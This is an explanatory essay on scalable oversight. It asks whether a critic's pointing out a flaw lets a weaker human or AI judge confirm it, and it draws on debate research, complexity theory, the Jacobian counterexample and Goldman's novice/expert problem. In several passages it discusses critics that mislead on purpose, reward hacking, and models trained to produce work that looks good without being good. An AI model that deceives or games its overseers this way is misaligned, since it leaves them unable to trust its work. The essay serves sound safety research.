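# Does pointing out a flaw let a weaker judge check it?

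## What does it mean to say that a flaw is easier to check once it is pointed out?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems doing work that the supervisor could not have done. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe it as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. It is needed because developers train these systems on ratings from people or other models. Training rewards the answers that score well, so it also rewards any flaw that the raters regularly miss. The problem continues after training because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the overseer of a system in use is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

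Supervisors already face work of this kind. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that coding systems produce more code than people can thoroughly review. Trębacz (2025), in a separate piece with the same title, reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case, in which Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone can read, so a proof-checking program called Lean checked it instead. There is no such program for research plans or legal briefs, and somebody still has to judge them.

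Critique-assisted evaluation splits the work between a critic and a judge. The critic, usually an AI model stronger than the judge, writes a critique, which is a statement that something specific in the answer is wrong. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the critique and decides whether the answer is good. Critics make mistakes, and some may mislead on purpose, so a critique can be sound (the flaw it names is real) or unsound (the flaw is not there).

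Pointing out flaws to a weaker judge makes sense only if confirming a named flaw takes much less skill than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) explicitly states a key assumption of this kind and gives an example from software, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. This leaves open which tasks are being compared and what would count as "easier", even though it sounds like common sense.

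### The four tasks

A logic puzzle, which Saunders and colleagues used as one of their artificial test problems, helps to keep the tasks apart. It consists of a formula over nine letters, a to i, each of which can be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause offers three alternatives, for example "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". A clause holds if at least one of its alternatives does. A solution gives every letter a value so that all the clauses hold together. (Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.)

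In the worked example, the proposed solution sets g to true, f to false and a to false, and gives values for the other six letters. The critique is that this solution does not satisfy the clause just quoted. The judge can check this by looking up three values, without knowing how to solve such a formula. The clause is satisfied only if g is false, f is true or a is true. Since g is true and both f and a are false, the clause is not satisfied and the solution is wrong.

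| Task | Starting point | Result | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an answer ("base task") | Question | An answer | Find values that make every clause hold |
| Say whether the answer has a flaw ("critiqueability") | Question and answer | Yes or no | Say whether any clause fails |
| Name the flaw ("critique") | Question and answer | A critique | Point to a clause that fails |
| Say whether a named flaw is real ("helpfulness") | Question, answer and critique | Yes or no | Look up three values |

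The assumption is that judging whether a named flaw is real is easier than judging whether the answer has any flaw, or naming one. A judge without a critic has to do the last two tasks alone.

This claim is narrower than the better-known principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, though the two are easily confused. The essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's research strategy, argues for the broader principle using examples such as games, consumer products and peer review. A paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and its reviews take about twelve hours in total, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77 percent of the time. But those reviewers find the flaws themselves, so their success doesn't show that a critic pointing out flaws would help.

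Pointing out a flaw can also make it easier to check when evaluation is harder than generation. The same essay concedes that when a reviewer is not allowed to run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it. A critic might still help, because the reviewer could perhaps follow an explanation of the planted line even if they could not have found it themselves.

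The label "helpful" doesn't show whether a critique is material, meaning whether the flaw it points out should change the verdict. In a sample that Saunders and colleagues print, a person marked as helpful a critique that corrected "principals" to "principles" in a summary about human rights policy. The flaw was real, but that doesn't settle whether it should change anyone's verdict on the summary. In the puzzle, every real flaw is material, because one failed clause makes the whole solution wrong.

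### Three rates and two conditions

Three rates turn the assumption into something that an experimenter can measure. The unaided detection rate is how often the judge finds a real flaw without help. The confirmation rate is how often the judge accepts a sound critique. The false acceptance rate is how often the judge accepts an unsound one. The assumption then amounts to two conditions, and both have to hold:

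- the confirmation rate is well above the unaided detection rate;
- the confirmation rate is well above the false acceptance rate.

Suppose a larger version of the puzzle has 100 clauses, exactly one of which fails, and the judge has time to read 30, picked at random. Without help, the judge finds the failing clause 30 percent of the time. Once a critic names it, a careful judge confirms the flaw nearly every time. If the critic instead names a clause that holds, such as "g is true, or f is false, or d is true", the judge sees that g is true and dismisses the critique. The rates are about 30, 100 and 0 percent, so both conditions hold by a wide margin.

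A judge who accepts whatever the critic writes would have the same 100 percent confirmation rate as the careful judge, far above 30 percent. An experimenter who measured only that rate would report a great success. But this judge also accepts every unsound critique. The verdict is the same whether the clause fails or holds, so it carries no information.

Bayes' rule shows how much an acceptance is worth:

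odds that the flaw is real, after the judge accepts = odds beforehand × (confirmation rate ÷ false acceptance rate)

If a judge's confirmation rate equals its false acceptance rate, its acceptance of a critique doesn't change the odds that the flaw is real. Suppose half of all critiques are sound. Out of a hundred critiques, a judge with a confirmation rate of 90 percent and a false acceptance rate of 10 percent will accept 45 sound ones and 5 unsound ones, so 90 percent of the flaws it accepts are real. A judge that accepts 90 percent of both kinds will accept 45 of each, so only half of the flaws it accepts are real, which is no better than accepting critiques at random.

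Unsound critiques can be common. Any critique that claims a flaw in a flawless answer is unsound, and a critic may have to write one anyway. Saunders and colleagues, for example, made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect. As answers improve, a critic that always objects is wrong more often. If only one critique in ten is sound, a judge who accepts 90 percent of sound critiques and 10 percent of unsound ones will accept nine of each out of a hundred, so a critique the judge accepts is as likely to be unsound as sound. Saunders and colleagues also concede that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

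In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose ranking AI models by whether their answers survive one another's critiques. They require a judge with a false acceptance rate of zero, meaning one who never upholds an invalid claim, so a single upheld critique proves an answer wrong. They point out that an answer against which no critique succeeds has only survived the the models that critiqued it. Checking three values in a formula can come close to a rate of zero, but most human judgement cannot, which is a reason to measure the rate instead of assuming it.

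How the judge reaches a "yes" also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judges who treat a critic's words as claims to verify from judges who treat them as testimony to summarize. Testimony is a statement that the judge takes on trust, or weighs by its source, without checking it. A judge who trusts a reliable critic will reach many correct verdicts. But the judge's agreement provides no evidence beyond the critic's track record, and trusting the critic stops working as soon as the critic errs in a new way or tries to deceive.

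The puzzle favors the assumption in two ways. First, Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial problems partly because critiques of them are easier to evaluate than the problems themselves, so the puzzle illustrates the assumption but isn't evidence for it. Second, the unaided judge lacks only time, and would find the flaw without a critic if given a free afternoon to check the hundred clauses. If a judge lacks skill, the ignorance that hid the flaw may also make the critique hard to follow, so the unaided detection rate and the confirmation rate could both be low.

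### Debate and consultancy

Much of the experimental work compares whole procedures, so a reader has to infer the three rates from the results. The best known procedure is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a motive to expose the other's errors and so serves as the other's critic.

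In consultancy, the judge hears only one speaker, who defends one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used consultancy as the baseline for debate, with the speaker arguing for the correct answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues worry that forcing a speaker to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak. In their version, the speaker produces an answer and argues for it. In the matching version of debate, a critic reads that answer and may agree or disagree.

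In consultancy, the judge has no critic and must find any flaw unaided while someone argues that there is none. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore gives some idea of how much critiques help, but the comparison combines several quantities. If the critic names the real flaw in a share *s* of the flawed answers, and the judge's confirmation rate is *c*, then sound critiques lead the judge to catch about *s* × *c* of those answers. The judge catches 45 percent if the critic finds half the flaws and the judge confirms 90 percent of them, or if the critic finds 90 percent and the judge confirms half. In the first case, the developer needs a better critic. The second case casts doubt on the assumption that a flaw is easier to check once it is pointed out, and a better critic may not help much.

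In some experiments, the judge can see only the passages of the source text that the debaters quote. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from giving the judge evidence, which is useful but different from making a visible flaw easier to check.

### A strong and a weak version

Some people who rely on the assumption hold a strong version, in which any flaw that a superhuman critic can see can be reduced to a claim that a weak judge can confirm. Others hold a weak version, in which many such flaws can be.

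Proponents of debate tend to hope for the strong version. Irving and colleagues conjecture that the best possible play yields honest information far beyond the judge's own capabilities, based on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They also allow that a flaw may itself be too hard to judge, in which case the agents would go on to point out flaws in the alleged flaw.

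Marro and colleagues defend only the weak version. They argue that many domains have certificates of failure, short pieces of evidence of a flaw that a routine check can confirm, but they exclude subjective evaluation and some claims that a thing exists. Saunders and colleagues also expect exceptions, such as the question of how to solve climate change. Assessing an answer may lead to complex economic questions, which may lead back to predictions about the effects of climate change, with nothing simpler to check at any stage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models on AI feedback, describes a more ordinary obstacle: verification is much harder when the judge has to derive the right answer independently than when the judge can spot an error in one place.

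The strong version covers every flaw, so a single real exception refutes it, and these cases make it hard to believe. A wrong solution to the logic puzzle must fail at least one clause, and a judge can check any clause with three lookups. Bad economic advice need not contain a flaw that can be checked so easily.

The weak version is much easier to defend, since a failing test case or an arithmetic error is enough to support it. It could still be very useful. Saunders and colleagues imagine a security vulnerability that no human knows about. Nobody could label code as having it, but a critic might point it out and a person might then verify it. But the weak version gives no assurance about the particular answer a judge is looking at, because that answer may have a flaw that is no easier to check once pointed out.

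Training could make that worse. In a discussion they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider a model that can produce good answers but cannot always explain why a worse answer is worse. Training on the judge's verdicts would then fail to discourage some bad answers, and the model would learn to produce work that looks good to people without being good. If they are right, the confirmation rate today does not reliably predict the rate after such training, even if it is high, because a growing share of the remaining flaws will be ones the judge cannot confirm.

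## Why might naming a flaw make it easier to check?

The simplest reason is that the reader no longer has to search for the flaw. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, one of them is false, and checking a claim takes three minutes. A reader who checks the claims in random order takes about five hours on average to reach the false one. If a critic names the false claim, the reader can check it in three minutes. In a report with 400 claims, the search takes twice as long, but checking the named claim still takes three minutes.

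In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give a mathematical version of this argument for software. They compare tools that find true statements about a program with tools that only check statements they are given. Within their model, they prove a precise version of the popular belief that finding is harder.

How much naming a flaw helps depends on whether the judge can check the named part by itself. In an addition problem from Saunders and colleagues, the answer given for 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The judge can confirm this by adding 5 and 9 in that column, which gives 14, and seeing that nothing carries over from the column to the right. But in 999,999 + 1 a carry runs through every column, so checking the first digit means checking all the others. A step in a long argument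 can depend on earlier steps in the same way.

The calculation also depends on the reader being able to tell within three minutes whether a claim is false. Naming the claim means the reader doesn't have to search for it, but doesn't make the claim itself easier to check.

### Critiques as certificates

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need, has a more exact version of the argument. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the evidence takes to find. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it.

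In co-NP, the counterpart of NP, every "no" answer has short, checkable evidence. The question "Is this answer free of flaws?" is in co-NP if every possible flaw has such evidence. A critique that supplies the evidence is then proof that the answer is wrong.

Naming a flaw can help even more than it does in the logic puzzle, where a patient judge could read all 100 clauses. In other problems, the judge could never finish the search. Suppose an engineer claims that an emergency plan will keep a hospital powered no matter which of 50 power lines fail. The lines can fail in about a quadrillion combinations. If a critic names one that cuts off the hospital, the judge can check it just by tracing the lines that still work.

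Irving and colleagues write questions of this kind as a formula:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is an answer *x* to the question *q* that the judge *H* accepts no matter what objection *y* a critic raises. In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues use the same classes to compare ways of training a model, treating people as polynomial-time computers. A model that imitates people can only learn to solve problems in P, because a person has to solve a problem to demonstrate the solution. A model that learns from people's ratings can reach NP and co-NP. Adding a critic takes it one level higher, to questions like the one about the hospital, and people only have to recognize a good critique.

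Longer debates extend the range of problems a judge can check to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. One example from Irving and colleagues is counting the prime numbers up to some huge limit. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100 (there are 25), with 15 in the lower half and 11 in the upper half. Bob says that the 11 is wrong. Alice has to split the 11 between two smaller ranges, and Bob again picks the one with the wrong count. After about seven splits, Alice is defending the claim that a single number, say 91, is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing it by 7.

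With a limit of a trillion, about forty splits are enough. Only Bob's last objection is a certificate; to confirm his first, the judge would have to test half a trillion numbers.

These results assume an extremely good judge. By the theorem, each problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. That judge is an algorithm designed for the problem. It never misreads a line or believes a speaker for sounding confident, and its false acceptance rate on the final check is zero by construction. Nobody can design a human judge this way. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and say there is some threshold of judging ability above which the debaters' ability is practically the only limit. They consider it an open question whether people are above that threshold.

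The original theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes that assumption. In its debates, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. The verifier is still an algorithm, so the result doesn't show how often a person would accept an unsound critique.

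### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics has the best real example of a flaw that was very hard to find but easy to confirm. The flaw was in the Jacobian conjecture, which is about functions that take several numbers and return the same number of them, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces the conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and, in its current form, to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939.

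Mathematicians calculate the Jacobian determinant from a function's derivatives. Where it isn't zero, different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture was that if a polynomial function's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are, and another polynomial function can recover the input from the output.

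On 20 July 2026 Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who also announced the Riemann proof, posted a counterexample that he credited to the model Claude Fable. It takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns three:

- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm it, a judge has to show that two inputs give the same output and that the determinant is constant. The inputs take a few lines of arithmetic. If x = 0, y = 0 and z = −1/4, nearly everything vanishes and the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, so that 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2:

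- first output: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second output: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third output: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes longer to check. The judge calculates the derivative of each output with respect to each input, nine in all, and combines them. Every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels, which leaves −2. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls this "a tedious but simple calculus exercise". Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for the calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and others published independent checks on the day of the announcement.

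Finding the function was far harder. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, it is easy to write a function that sends two inputs to one output, or one with a constant determinant, but hard to write one that does both. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) explains why a blind search would be unlikely to succeed. For a function of this size, about 1,300 equations must hold for the determinant to be constant, but a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

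The post of 21 July gives the number of equations as 1,299, but the formula beside it, (21 × 20 × 19) ÷ 6 − 1, equals 1,329. Few readers would find this error themselves, but anyone with a calculator can confirm it once someone points it out. The error doesn't matter here, since both numbers are far larger than 120.

The judge doesn't need to understand how Claude found the function or why it works. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, thinks the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" beyond the fact that there are a lot of polynomials. That may be a fair complaint about its mathematical interest, but a judge who only needs a verdict can still conclude that the conjecture is false for three or more variables. The two-variable case remains open.

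A critic has to provide the certificate, though, not just report that one exists. Soon after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample turned up. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source. Cook's question didn't include the formula, so Claude had nothing to calculate and relied on what it already knew.

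### What different flaws cost to confirm

A flaw shown by a counterexample is among the easiest to confirm. The table sorts five common kinds of flaw by how much work the judge still has to do after reading a critique.

| Flaw | What a critic can supply | What the judge still has to do | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | A case in which the answer fails | Work through that case | Yes |
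| Contradiction with a source | The two conflicting passages | Compare them | Yes, if the source is reliable |
| Invalid step | The step and what it relies on | Decide whether one follows from the other | Only where the rules of inference are explicit |
| Omission | The missing item | Check that it is missing and decide whether it belongs | For the absence, but usually not for the importance |
| Poor judgement of weight or probability | A different judgement | Weigh the considerations again | No |

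A claim that a source contradicts is easier to refute than one the source merely fails to support. One sample summary in Saunders and colleagues' paper says that Los Angeles was using a Navy ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots. The critique is that the article doesn't claim this. No passage can prove that, so the judge has to read the whole article. When a passage does reveal a flaw, quoting it saves the judge some searching. Saunders and colleagues found that adding quotations to critiques saved people a little under a minute per task but didn't help them find more flaws.

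How hard it is to confirm that a step is invalid depends on how far the critic can break it down. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their disagreement to whether "the free functor from sets to groups is unique" follows from three other statements. These say that this functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A reader who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. This works only because both debaters accept the three statements. If they disagreed about one, the judge would need to know what it meant.

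Omissions are harder to check than they look, because the judge has to decide whether the missing content matters. In another sample from Saunders and colleagues, a summary of a story's setting leaves out that the story takes place in a video game. Anyone can see that the summary doesn't mention this, and it plainly matters because the question was about the setting. The importance of an omission is usually less obvious, because a summary has to leave out almost everything. An omission has a full certificate only when something fixes in advance what the answer must contain. In an artificial task about alphabetizing words, for example, the question lists the words, so any missing word is an error. Most of the critiques that the model wrote for real summaries were about missing content, so its most common kind of objection often lacks a full certificate.

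A judge can't check a judgement of weight or probability by looking up a fact. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday, Alice objects to Bali because a passport won't arrive in time, and the judge can look up how long passports take. The judge couldn't do that if she objected that warm beaches matter less than Bob thinks. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, debaters should have to state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack overconfidence. That makes the objection more specific, but the judge still has to decide whether, for example, 80 percent is too high. Even the outcome may not settle this, because an event with an 80 percent chance fails to happen one time in five.

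The climate question that Saunders and colleagues give as an exception belongs here. They chose their four artificial tasks because the critiques are easy to check. On each task, a hand-written program could decide whether a critique was valid. Those tasks are therefore at the easy end of the table, and good results on them are weak evidence about the rest of it.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

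Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Its formal argument is that this is provably true of a large class of problems if P ≠ NP. It also gives everyday examples: people wouldn't watch a sport if they couldn't tell who was winning, and assessing employees' work would be too expensive for companies if it took as long as doing the work.

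The everyday examples are biased towards things that are easy to judge, because people have already selected them. A sport that spectators can't follow, for instance, loses its audience. Nutritional supplements, Leike's own exception, haven't gone through this selection. Buyers can't test a supplement without expensive laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what their makers claim. Even if a critic names the flaw, such as a capsule containing half the stated dose, the buyer still needs the laboratory to confirm it.

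In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth makes a similar complaint about the formal argument. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so if P and NP differ, that shows only that verification is easier than generation in cases where verification is easy. His counterexample is the problem of deciding whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will.

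Several commenters replied that a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof that it does. This is a good answer for someone delegating a task, though it means rejecting some programs that would have worked. It is less helpful to someone who has to judge a particular existing program.

Wentworth's example also implies that no routine check can confirm every named flaw. Suppose a critic objects that a program runs forever. If every such program had a certificate that passed the judge's check, a computer could determine whether any program stops by running it while trying out possible certificates, until either the program stopped or a certificate passed. No computer can do this for every program, so whatever routine check the judge uses, some programs run forever and have no certificate that would pass it. This leaves open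 whether any critic could know about such a flaw. If the program is instead required to stop within a minute, the judge can confirm a failure by running it for a minute.

By contrast, a named flaw is easy to check in hashing, another of Leike's exceptions. Hashing turns a file into a short string of characters by a fixed recipe that nobody can practically run backwards. Hashing a picture of a dog is easy, but nobody can tell from the string alone that the picture showed a dog. If the picture was actually of a cat, a critic who has it can give it to the judge, who applies the recipe, gets the same string and sees the cat. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts such exceptions and says that what matters is whether the principle holds for the work people care about. He claims that it holds for academic research, but neither hashing nor halting can show that.

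In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter conceded that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place and the defender has to look everywhere. But the commenter argued that a correct claim about a particular weakness is quite easy to verify in practice, and asked for an example of one that isn't. Some entries in the Underhanded C competition, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, had seemed fairly easy for laypeople to recognize once somebody pointed out the trick.

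A defender of Wentworth's view answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The first commenter replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so people can look for flaws that take an hour or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. That seems right for software, because a working attack gives a judge who can't follow the explanation a counterexample to watch. However, the competition favors flaws that judges can understand, since an entry can't win otherwise. Another commenter had known exactly what certain bugs were but still couldn't write tests to verify the fixes.

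Confirming flaws one at a time also doesn't show that none are left. The same commenter described a loop in which an AI names a problem, people fix it, and the AI names another. Each fix may be a real improvement, but people also want to know when the work is safe to use, and calling it safe is a claim about every part of it. A different commenter gave the example of a plan that must not contain a secret message. A critic can expose a message by decoding it in front of the judge, but can't point to anything that shows the plan has none.

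## What does a judge need in order to confirm an objection?

Naming a flaw spares the judge the search, but the judge still has other work to do. To confirm an objection by checking it, a judge has to get through five steps:

1. understand the words of the critique;
2. find the passage it is about;
3. know the rule that the passage allegedly breaks;
4. establish that the passage really breaks the rule;
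5. decide whether that matters to the answer as a whole.

Suppose a city picks 20 schools with 50 pupils each and offers a tutoring programme in ten of them as a trial. An AI system analyses the test scores and reports that tutored pupils scored 4 points higher, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The standard error measures how much such a result would vary by chance. By a common rule of thumb, an effect at least twice its standard error is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. This effect is 2.7 times its standard error, so the AI recommends the programme for every school.

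A critic objects that the analysis ignores clustering and that the standard error is therefore too small. The judge is a city official who has never studied statistics.

The critic is right. The analysis treated the scores of all 1,000 pupils as independent, but pupils at the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so their scores tend to be alike. Fifty pupils from one school therefore provide less information than 50 from different schools.

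### How each step can fail

The official may think "clustering" means that the scores bunch around the average. If she then looks at a chart and sees no bunching, she will dismiss a sound critique. A one-sentence definition would prevent this.

Even if the official understands the word, she may not find the passage, because the omission isn't stated anywhere in the analysis. The closest thing is a remark that 500 pupils were compared with 500 others. The critic can quote that remark, but the official would have to read the rest of the analysis to make sure the correction isn't in an appendix.

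The third step requires knowledge she doesn't have, namely that when whole schools receive a programme, the analysis must allow for the similarity of pupils within a school. She can understand this rule without knowing whether it is true. Another critic might object that a comparison of averages requires at least 2,000 pupils. No such rule exists, but it would sound just as plausible to her.

An official who knows the rule may still be unable to apply it. Suppose the analysis had included the line "standard errors are clustered by school". That line means the correction was made, but an official who had only just learned that clustering is a problem could easily take it as evidence of the flaw.

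The last step is materiality. How much the correction matters depends on how alike the pupils within a school are. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is usually between 0 (no more alike than pupils from different schools) and 1 (identical). With 50 pupils per school, the standard error has to grow by a factor of

√(1 + 49ρ)

If ρ is 0.01, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the effect is 2.2 times the standard error. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error rises to 3.6 points, and the effect is 1.1 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. The analysis breaks the same rule in both cases, but the flaw undermines the result only in the second. Even then, the official might reasonably buy the programme if several better trials had found that it works.

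A critic can mislead a judge about how much flaws matter without saying anything false. If the critic lists twelve real but trivial mistakes in a good analysis, the judge might confirm all twelve and wrongly reject the analysis. Experimenters therefore need to measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts as well as her confirmation rate.

A judge can fail at any step, so small chances of error add up. If she has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right after getting the earlier ones right, she completes all five only 59 percent of the time. If the critic supplies definitions and quotations that make the first two steps certain, this rises to 73 percent. Her measured confirmation rate could be higher than that, because she can skip the steps and take the critic's word.

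### What a novice can assess

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice can't tell whether it is true. Exoteric statements are outside that field, and the novice may be able to assess them.

A statement can be esoteric because it uses words the novice doesn't know, or because the novice understands it but can't tell whether it is true. Defining "clustering" therefore lets the official understand a statement that uses the word, but the official still can't tell whether it is true. Goldman adds that novices are badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, even when they know what the evidence is.

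A statement that laypeople can't check (an esoteric one) can become one that they can (an exoteric one). Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether a repair worked.

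A critic can sometimes bring about this change on purpose. In the tutoring example, the critic could take scores from a year when no school had the programme, label ten schools "tutored" at random, run the same analysis, and repeat this 1,000 times with new labels. Since the labels mean nothing, a sound analysis should find a significant effect about 50 times. If ρ is 0.1, this one will find one about 400 times. The official can then see that something is wrong even if she has never heard of the rule. She has to trust that the critic ran the test honestly, but a colleague can run it again.

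If a statement remains esoteric, the novice can only assess the speaker. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence for this:

- how the experts' arguments fare against each other;
- how many other experts agree;
- credentials and ratings from other experts;
- interests and biases;
- track records.

A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to assess the issue itself, because training gives experts a significant edge. This seriously challenges critique-assisted evaluation, which asks the judge to do that. The best answer is that the judge only has to settle one named point, not the whole dispute. A good critic may be able to make that point something a novice can check, but the challenge still applies when the critic can't.

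### Do the indirect signs work for a persuasive AI?

Goldman was writing about human experts, and several of his signs are less useful when the speaker is an AI system trained to persuade.

Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves some unanswered, a novice can reasonably take this as inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Both signs are useful only if ignorant speakers run out of things to say. A language model can write a fluent reply to almost anything, so its reply is very little evidence that it knows the subject.

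Agreement among several AI critics can be just as uninformative. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support for his opinion. As with a judge's acceptance, a second critic's agreement raises the odds that a flaw is real only if the critic is more likely to agree when the flaw is real than when it isn't. Once one copy of a model has objected, a second copy might agree 95 percent of the time whether or not the flaw is real, which would leave the odds unchanged. If a more independent critic agreed with 90 percent of sound objections and 30 percent of unsound ones, its agreement would triple the odds.

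Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, the second copy still adds nothing. How far this applies to real AI critics depends on how close they are to being copies, and models with similar training may well share mistakes.

An AI's test results are the closest thing it has to credentials. They measure its average performance on the test questions, but the judge has to decide whether one particular objection is correct.

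People's interests can be strong evidence of bias. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of the reports with drug company sponsors. In a debate between AI systems, though, both speakers win by convincing the judge, so the judge has reason to be careful with both but can't use their interests to choose between them.

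Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they are easier to get for an AI critic than for an expert witness. A juror can't investigate a witness's past, but a developer can give a critic thousands of answers with known flaws and count its mistakes. However, this record covers only objections whose truth somebody could establish. A critic trained to persuade could be reliable on those and unreliable on the ones nobody can check, where the judge most needs help.

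### When one correct person convinces a group

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in groups of people. One member has the right answer, and the others have to recognize it. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues called a solution "demonstrable" if it meets four conditions, which Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, summarize:

- the group agrees on a system of words or mathematics;
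- there is enough information to find the solution within that system;
- members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution;
- the member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

A stronger critic mainly helps with the last condition. The city official fails the third.

When all four hold, people can be very good at telling right arguments from wrong ones. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014), 42 students answered short problems such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant.

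In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and 18 switched. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, and none switched. This is roughly a confirmation rate of 45 percent and a false acceptance rate of zero. The students were judging objections to their own answers, which may have made them more stubborn than an outside judge. Still, a single correct argument failed to persuade them more than half the time, even though all of them could presumably do the addition needed to check a bat-and-ball problem.

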